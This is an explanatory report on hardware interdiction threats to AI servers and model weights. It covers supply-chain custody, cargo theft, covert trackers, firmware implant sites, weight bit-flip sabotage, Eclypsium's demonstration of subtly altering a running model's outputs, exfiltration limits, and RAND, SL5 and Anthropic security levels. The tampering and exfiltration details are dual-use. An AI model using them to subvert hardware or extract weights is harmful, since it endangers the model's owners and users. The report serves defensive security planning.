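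A buyer can reduce this risk by removing every memory module when the server arrives, checking the slots and fitting modules bought separately. This would expose an interposer of the kind used in the experiments, but to find one built into the motherboard beneath a slot, the buyer would again need an x-ray and a trustworthy image of a clean board.

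## Could an AI server be altered on its way to a data centre?

A capable intelligence agency could probably intercept an AI server and alter it. The server changes hands several times before it reaches its owner, thieves and US investigators have both got into such shipments, and many of its parts run firmware, which an agency could try to modify. There is no publicly known case of a spying implant being added to an AI server in transit. To gain intelligence, the agency would also have to pick a server that ends up doing something valuable and get data out of a well-guarded building.

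### From chip to rack

The route varies, but a server with Nvidia accelerators usually starts with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips. Other companies supply the memory and mount the finished chips on boards. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, or a contract manufacturer such as Quanta, then assembles and tests the machine. Freight companies take it to the data centre, often through a warehouse.

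| Stage | Who usually has custody | Whether papers or labels reveal the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture and packaging | Chip foundry and packaging companies | Rarely, since most chips don't yet belong to a particular order |
| Board manufacture | Contract manufacturer | Sometimes, if a large customer ordered its own design |
| Server assembly and testing | Server maker or contract manufacturer | Usually, in the order |
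| Freight and customs | Forwarder, airline, trucking company, customs office | Often, on the label, the booking or the customs papers |
| Warehouse | Logistics company or distributor | Often, in the delivery instructions |
| Installation | Data centre operator and its contractors | Yes |

Interdiction makes most sense in the freight and warehouse stages, when the server is complete and has a buyer who can't yet examine it.

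A server's shipping label may not show which AI company will use it. Many AI companies rent servers from a cloud company, which receives the equipment and may decide later which customer gets it. But companies often announce their large data centres, and a decoy address would hardly hide the delivery of a thousand full racks.

### What cargo thieves can reach

Thieves have stolen AI equipment at several points on this route. In December 2024, they took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a Californian warehouse, a day before the chips were due at a Supermicro plant (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). In July 2025, thieves in Nevada stole a truck shipment worth $15 million that the logistics company Ceva was managing (Fortune, 2026).

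Some thieves use paperwork to pose as a legitimate carrier and drive away with the load. Verisk CargoNet, which tracks cargo crime in the United States and Canada, found that these "fictitious pickups" rose from 18% to roughly 25% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026, as Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reported. Warehouses and distribution centres were the most common targets. FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet releases Q2 cargo theft report to highlight rising financial losses* (2026) also lists hacked business email among the thieves' methods. The NSA's team similarly used hacked computers to prepare its 2013 interception.

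An escort doesn't always protect a shipment. Investigators for the magazine WIRED described two trucks of AI hardware that disappeared on the way from Silicon Valley to Southern California after other drivers disabled their escort vehicles, ramming one from behind and spinning another off the road. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, investigators think the truck drivers were involved. Two freight security specialists confirmed the incidents to WIRED, but five law enforcement agencies did not.

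A tracking device also does not prove who has the goods. ORNL, a US national laboratory, reports that international criminal networks fake GPS signals to steal loaded trucks. A buyer could therefore see a normal route on the screen while the truck was somewhere else.

These thefts are still fairly rare. Claims Journal reports 20 thefts of computers and accessories in the quarter, down from 24 a year earlier. Thefts worth at least $1 million rose from nine to 19, and many of those involved electronics or data-centre materials, so thieves seem to be choosing more valuable loads.

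A thief has a much easier job than the NSA had, because the thief can rip open the packaging and never has to return anything. In September 2026 thieves took two trailers overnight, one with Nvidia's name on it, from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company in California. They broke the trailers open, found 40,000 pounds of sand that the company used as test weight, and left. Workers noticed the next morning. An agency trying to alter hardware secretly would have had to know what was inside beforehand and return the trailers before anyone missed them.

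In June 2026, Rogelberg writes, investigators near Chicago found $1 million of data-centre equipment reported stolen in Florida. The thieves presumably wanted to sell it, but the owner has no record of who handled it between the theft and the recovery, and would be wise to test it as carefully as second-hand equipment.

### Trackers inside servers

US authorities have come closer to interdiction. Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) reported that they had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips, to find out whether smugglers were diverting them to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from companies such as Dell and Supermicro.

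Most of the trackers were in the packaging. But two of the people said one 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro machines.

All of these sources were anonymous. An affidavit in a US court case about smuggled Nvidia chips gives their account some support. It quotes one alleged smuggler telling another to look carefully for a tracker on Quanta servers, which shows that smugglers expected trackers but not that these servers had any. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to place trackers in its shipments, and Supermicro declined to comment.

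If the account is right, someone working for the US government, or with its approval, added a device to an AI server before the server reached its final recipient, which is much of what interdiction involves. It is not known where along the route this happened or who did it. The Commerce Department's export enforcement bureau was typically involved, sometimes with the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations. Reuters does not mention the NSA.

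The legal position is also clearer than it is for the NSA's load stations. Export agents sometimes installed a tracker with administrative approval. At other times they got a warrant from a judge, which made the evidence easier to use in court. The shipping company might consent or might not know about the tracker. The practice dates back to at least 1985, when US customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it.

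However, a tracker is much simpler than an implant. It needs a battery and a radio, and it can sit in an empty corner of the case without touching the server's circuits. It doesn't have to survive a firmware check, and it only has to work until the server arrives. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely searched diverted servers for trackers, so their use was no longer fully secret. An implant meant to stay in a data centre for years would have to be much better hidden.

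Smuggling gives an agency opportunities to alter AI servers. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had supplied China with computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's total, according to Rogelberg. Those servers go through resellers who work in secret, and the final buyer can hardly ask the manufacturer to confirm what it shipped. Buyers of smuggled servers are probably more exposed than any other AI server buyers today to the kind of operation the NSA ran against Syria.

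### Parts that run their own firmware

An agency that got an AI server to a workshop could hide an implant in many places, but few of them would give the implant direct access to the model.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) has the widest control. It stays on when the main processors are off, has its own network connection, and can restart the server or boot it from a different disk. On many servers it can also install a new BIOS. It doesn't normally handle the weights, so an attacker would use it to change what runs on the main processors. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists ways around server firmware checks among the weaknesses that AI companies neglect. Data centres usually keep the BMCs on a separate management network, which limits where an implant in one could send data. But an attacker who got onto that network might be able to reach every other BMC.

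Network cards can write directly to a server's memory, and in AI clusters they often move data straight from one accelerator to another. The NSA Playset project's expansion-card implant, which read a computer's memory, shows the risk of giving a card such access. A modern server can confine each card to certain areas of memory if the owner has switched that protection on. Even then, an altered card would still handle all the data it was meant to carry, which during training can include parts of the model.

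The accelerators, which are graphics processors in most AI servers, hold the weights while the model is running. Their makers sign the firmware, so an agency would need a flaw or a signing key to change it, but the memory can be attacked in other ways. Osborne reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing a single bit in a graphics processor's memory.

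One bit can do so much because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits record the number's size as a power of two, and the largest of those five counts for 2¹⁶. If a weight is 0.02 and that bit flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes

0.02 × 2¹⁶ ≈ 1,311

A value that large can swamp the calculations that follow. An operator would soon notice this sabotage and could fix it by loading the model again. To change a model's behaviour subtly, an attacker would have to know which weights to alter and by how much.

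Storage drives hold saved copies of the weights, and Kaspersky has found hard drive firmware that spies had rewritten. If the server encrypts the weights before saving them, an altered drive holds only the encrypted copy. The drive could still supply false startup code, as IRATEMONK did, but Secure Boot should now reject it.

Altering a power supply would give an attacker the least access. In many server models, the power supply contains a small controller that reports electricity use and accepts commands. Altered firmware in that controller could switch the server off, perhaps damage it, or reveal when it was busy, but the AI model's weights never pass through the power supply.

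### Eclypsium's demonstration

The most relevant recent experiment examined what an attacker could do to a model after getting into the machine it runs on. The security company Eclypsium published the work, done with Nvidia, in October 2026. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that the method could make chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers.

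The company also argued that the change could be too small to notice, which is more worrying. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes its example of a model that writes software. A slight change while the model was running could make it more likely to weaken the checks on a website's identity, or to choose an unsafe outside component. Programmers who used the code would then pass on the weakness without knowing where it came from. This is plausible but harder than making a model give bad answers, because the model would have to keep working normally in every other way.

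A change made in memory would also go undetected if the owner checked the saved file of weights against a known hash before loading it. The attacker would alter the weights after they were loaded, so the file would still match the hash.

According to Geller, Eclypsium considers the host software the easiest target: the operating system, its kernel and the drivers for the graphics processors. But it is the least useful place to hide an implant in an intercepted shipment, because the buyer will normally install its own operating system and drivers. An agency would have to attack the host software from the firmware, as DEITYBOUNCE did, or from an added part. A hacker who broke in over the network after installation could attack it directly.

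Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells monitoring for AI servers, which includes comparing their firmware with a database of more than 30 million known-good files. It also advises customers to confirm that a new server matches its expected configuration and that nobody altered it after it left the manufacturer. This advice is sound, and the NSA's own purchasing guide recommends much the same, but Eclypsium gains if buyers think the danger is large. Nvidia's involvement makes the work somewhat more credible, since Nvidia has little to gain from showing that its customers' machines can be subverted.

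### How an AI server differs from Syria's router

The NSA's best-documented success with this method was its operation against the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment (STE). An AI server would be a less convenient target in most ways.

| | STE's backbone equipment in 2010 | AI server in a large data centre today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Several devices | Often thousands of nearly identical servers |
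| Knowledge of final use | The NSA knew they were for the internet backbone | The site may be known, but the owner can assign the work after delivery |
| Connection to the internet | A beacon could call out | Often only through a controlled gateway, or none |
| Value of one foothold | National traffic, and a way into the mobile network | The work on that server, and perhaps a way to others |
| Chance of discovery | Low | Higher for altered firmware, still low for a passive added part |

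The first two differences make each other worse. Suppose a company orders 10,000 servers and later picks 500 at random to run its most valuable model. If an agency alters one server from the order, it has a 5% chance of reaching that model. If it alters 20, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

But the owner now has 20 chances to find an implant. If each implant has a 1% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is about 18%. After finding one, the owner would presumably search the whole order. If the company had chosen the 500 before delivery and the agency knew which they were, altering one would be enough.

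The calculation understates the buyer's risk in one way. Large AI systems often arrive as complete racks designed for a particular kind of work, and a company may fill a whole building with them for one purpose. An agency that altered any server there could be fairly sure what it would be used for.

The discovery row is the hardest to judge. STE probably had no signed list of parts to check, while a large AI company can test the firmware of every machine automatically. Its technicians also open servers to replace failed parts and might notice something odd. But they are looking for faults rather than implants, and in a building with thousands of servers they may replace a part without looking further.

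The routers and switches in an AI data centre are probably the closest equivalent to STE's equipment. There are far fewer of them than servers, their purpose is obvious from the order, and each carries traffic for many machines. An agency with one chance to intercept a delivery might well choose a router over a server. Encrypting traffic between the servers would prevent an altered router from exposing its contents, if the owner accepted slower communication.

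### From one server to the model weights

A working implant in the right server would give its operator a copy of the weights only if at least four other things also went wrong for the owner.

1. The server has to hold the weights, or enough of them to be useful. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight has about 1.1 TB. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB and would just fit, with little room left to run it. Owners often split large models across several servers, in which case an implant in one would see only a part.
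2. The implant has to read the weights in usable form. A joint paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a security research company and the maker of the Claude models, describes how protected memory and attestation can guard a model in use. The owner can withhold the key to the weights from a machine that fails attestation, although the memory-bus experiments of 2025 got around this kind of protection.
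3. The data has to leave the building. STE's call records were small enough to copy a little at a time, but the weights are one enormous file. At 100 megabits per second, 1 TB takes about 22 hours to send. At 1 megabit per second it takes about three months, during which the owner may replace the model.
4. Nobody has to notice, or at least not in time. A server that normally sends out short answers would stand out if it began sending a terabyte to an unfamiliar address. The operator could hide this by sending slowly, but that brings back the problem of time.

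An added radio, like those in the ANT catalog, would avoid the owner's network. But its signal would have to get out of a metal rack in a building full of electrical noise and reach a nearby receiver for as long as the transfer took. That seems much less practical for a terabyte of data than for keystrokes or passwords.

An implant may be more useful for stealing a server's credentials than for copying the model's weights directly. A server that loads a model needs permission to fetch it from storage, and stolen credentials could let the implant's operator use another machine to request it. As in the Syrian case, the altered device would give access to something more valuable. The owner can limit the damage by giving each server short-lived credentials that work only for its current job, and by capping how much data can leave the storage system. Both measures also work against hackers who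 break in over the internet, so an AI company has reason to adopt them even if it doubts that anyone will intercept its shipments.

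## How seriously do AI security plans take tampered hardware?

The main security plans for AI models treat tampered hardware as a real threat, but their strictest measures against it belong to security levels that are still out of reach, or that Anthropic, for one, won't promise to meet alone. The plans also rely heavily on choosing a trustworthy supplier, which is a good defence against factory tampering but not against interdiction, because interdiction doesn't need the manufacturer's help.

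### RAND's five levels

Many of these plans use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research institute RAND (2024) of what it would take to stop people from stealing a leading model. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, and defined five security levels, each of which includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures on hardware |
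|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices that block malicious code |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Purchases only from vetted suppliers; searches of the premises for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Code audits of all hardware; physical limits on outgoing data |
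| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Only in-house or highly trusted hardware; frequent inspections |

By these definitions, TAO's everyday work would belong at SL4, where RAND put countries that can run more than 100 such operations a year. TAO ran 279 in 2010. SL5 is for the few operations that matter most to the strongest states, and stealing a leading AI model could easily be one of them.

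RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers about supply chain attacks and physical access. They also disagreed more about what strong states could do than about what weaker attackers could do. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so RAND warned that its assessment might understate the threat.

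Attackers other than states can now buy some hardware implants. RAND noted that a USB cable with a hidden chip, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, costs as little as $180. The NSA's COTTONMOUTH-I, a similar device, cost $20,300 in 2008. Most criminals presumably still can't intercept a chosen company's servers, alter them and send them on unnoticed.

RAND cited the Snowden disclosures to show that the NSA had tried, with mixed success, to get deliberate backdoors into widely used technology. It also cited a 2013 *Washington Post* report on US plans for millions of implants to show how large state operations can be. It did not use the NSA record as evidence of interdiction.

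Its examples of supply chain attacks include Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company and weakened its devices. Another example is alleged Chinese attacks on computer hardware that gave access to the servers of top US companies. This sounds like Bloomberg's Supermicro story, which is probably wrong. The examples don't include the much better documented interception of Syria's network equipment.

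RAND's rules on suppliers do little against interdiction. At SL3, a company should buy from reputable suppliers and avoid any accused of espionage. At SL5, a highly reliable source, such as the national security community, should recommend every outside supplier. Neither rule would protect a buyer whose router came from an honest supplier but passed through a load station on the way.

Some of the other measures would help more. SL4 calls for an audit of the code in all hardware, although RAND described network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap. At SL5, staff would often, perhaps weekly, inspect every device on the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

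RAND's limit on outgoing data could work even if nobody finds the implant. For SL4, RAND suggested that the data leaving a protected site in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 characters of plain text a second. An implant that used the whole allowance would need 20 years to send the model. The company could enforce the limit with a slow cable, which is much easier to trust than a network card. But the limit could be too low for a busy chatbot, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were practical.

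### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND believed that no company could reach SL5 in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the group's first draft, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They ask for several measures on hardware:

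- The company tests a sample of its AI accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that they keep other parts of the server out of their memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware.
- It inspects critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, for example with x-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
- Accelerators that handle the weights detect tampering, and may erase their data in response.
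- The company buys from lists of qualified manufacturers and, where possible, from more than one.

The accelerator tests check only a sample, so they are better at finding a bad batch than a single intercepted machine. An accelerator with a passive tap on one of its wires could also pass all three tests. The inspections are better suited to detecting interdiction, but the draft refers companies to existing NIST guidance for these, as it does for most of its rules on suppliers. It doesn't specify how many parts to inspect or where to get a clean one for comparison. Its open questions about supply chains all concern malicious data.

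Thiergart and colleagues propose other measures that may do more against interdiction, though they propose them for other reasons. They would cut the network off from the outside world and limit how fast data can leave the part that holds the weights. They would also put the servers in that part in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The shielding is mainly meant to stop spies from picking up the equipment's own emissions. But it covers frequencies up to 10 GHz, including those used by mobile phones and most Wi-Fi, so it should also block signals from a hidden radio like the ones in the ANT catalog, at least while the rack is closed.

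The shielding requirement comes from an NSA specification, but the draft cites no source on the agency's interceptions. Its contributors probably knew about them, since they included Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director who had earlier run TAO. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind also contributed, though their contributions don't commit their companies to the standard.

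The US government is also working on the subject. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes draft NIST guidance, SP 800-239, that covers threats to the hardware supply chain. NIST (2026) scheduled a July workshop whose agenda included talks on the SL5 draft and RAND's work on SL3.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's policy shows how a company can endorse a high level of security without committing to reach it. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic would judge ASL-3 security by whether it strongly protected model weights from theft by non-state attackers. That test left out foreign intelligence services, the attackers most likely to intercept a server.

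The standard also became narrower that month. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that a revised footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding security plans that addressed deliveries, but mainly of office equipment. It planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers "for secure chain of custody" and to provide accessories from secure sources. Buying directly removes a reseller who might tamper with a laptop, but a courier still has to deliver it. The plans also included regular searches of the company's premises for surveillance devices. The hardware item didn't mention servers, which hold far more of the model than a laptop should.

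Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) became more ambitious about defending against states in February 2026, but only in its advice to the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could greatly help moderately resourced groups make new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. For SL4, RAND recommends that a company audit all its hardware. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help make weapons. For models that could speed up AI research, it promises ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April that these projects had begun.

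Anthropic had earlier committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic now argues that if it held back to meet a strict standard while its competitors carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. That may be right about competition, but it makes defences against interdiction depend on what other companies do. A company that audits every network card pays for it alone, and its customers can't easily see the benefit.

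### Passwords first, or hardware?

The first argument for leaving hardware until later is that most attackers get in by other means. Eclypsium, citing Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, says that stolen or misused credentials had long been the leading cause of breaches and that software flaws had nearly caught up. Eclypsium sells hardware monitoring, so it has no incentive to exaggerate the importance of passwords.

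The simpler methods are also cheap. RAND found a phishing service that could defeat multifactor authentication for $400 a month, and previously unknown software flaws priced from $10,000 to $2.5 million. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used methods such as deceptive messages and hijacked phone numbers to get sensitive information from Microsoft and Nvidia. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk, and a spy agency that could bribe an engineer might have little reason to tamper with a server.

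The NSA's record supports this view as well, since TAO worked mostly over the internet and seems to have kept interdiction for hard targets.

People who want to act on hardware now can reply that an AI company with good security becomes one of those hard targets. An SL5 network, cut off from the internet and full of valuable data, is much like the "isolated or complex networks" that the NSA used supply chain operations to enter. Breach statistics are weak evidence about such targets, because they mostly cover ordinary crimes that somebody noticed. An attacker with $1 billion could also buy 400 software flaws at the top price RAND found, so it could afford to try several methods at once.

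The total cost of an interception can also be misleading. RAND pointed out that a state that has already built the capability for an attack spends much less than the total to carry it out. An agency with a workshop, trained staff and contacts along the route doesn't have to pay for them again with each parcel.

Long lead times are another reason to start early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop and that a company can't influence a chip's design retroactively. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that data centres' dependence on some Chinese-made components creates a lasting vulnerability, and urges governments to map these components and replace them. This argument concerns factory tampering more than interdiction, but it shows why a company may not be able to fix its hardware supply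 quickly.

Supporters of the cheaper measures can answer that many of them, such as short-lived credentials and limits on outgoing data, also restrict what an implant can do, whereas x-raying equipment helps only against altered hardware. This seems right, and it is a good reason to pay for these containment measures before inspections.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose a state tries three independent methods against a company, with the hypothetical chances of success below.

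| Method | Company with ordinary security | Company that has dealt with passwords and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 30% | 1% |
| Insiders | 20% | 1% |
| Tampered hardware | 2% | 2% |
| **At least one succeeds** | **45%** | **4%** |
| **At least one succeeds if hardware is perfectly safe** | **44%** | **2%** |

The first total is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.98), and the others work the same way. Perfect hardware security would barely reduce the first company's risk but would halve the second's remaining risk. The real effect would probably be larger, because a state that could no longer steal a password would put more effort into the hardware.

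RAND gives similar advice. It generally recommends that companies complete one security level properly before spending heavily on the next, but that a company in a hurry start early on measures that take a long time. It doesn't settle which measures matter most, and its experts agreed less about that than about what belonged at each level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's July 2026 follow-up on protecting research ideas, also leaves companies to set priorities within each level.

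### Buyers inside and outside the United States

The right priority also depends on the buyer. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model has no secret weights to protect, though it still has patients' data and needs the model to work correctly. It should probably spend its money on ordinary security. A company with one of the world's most capable models has much more reason to worry about tampering with its hardware deliveries.

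A US company's main adversaries are foreign intelligence services, so the NSA's record is mainly useful as evidence of what a capable service can do. There is no comparable record of China or Russia intercepting computers on their way to US buyers, but part of the supply route runs through Asia, and another well-funded agency could use the NSA's method. RAND also suggests that US companies ask their government which manufacturers to trust.

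A developer outside the United States may have to treat the NSA as a potential adversary, even though most leading AI chips come from US companies. If it asked US officials for a list of trusted suppliers, it would be seeking advice from a possible attacker. Its own government may not have the expertise to give that advice instead.

China raised this concern publicly in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, but gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August, Chinese authorities reportedly urged local companies to avoid the H20.

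The NSA once reassured Cisco's customers by saying that the US government used the same products. That reassurance doesn't apply to the H20, since US agencies had no reason to buy a chip made for China. But a backdoor in every H20 would have been much riskier for a US agency than altering a few servers on their way to one Chinese developer.

Nvidia's denial covered only the chips it makes, not what somebody else might add to a server in transit. Reuters' report on the trackers in AI server shipments appeared within weeks of the summons. There is no evidence that the trackers gave access to any data, but Chinese buyers could reasonably take them as a sign that US agencies could still get at the equipment.

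A Chinese developer can reduce this risk by buying Chinese chips, since shipments that stay in China are harder for the NSA to intercept. But buying a domestic brand does not rule out tampering. The ANT catalog included implants for Huawei's routers and firewalls, and the NSA could install the router implant over the internet.
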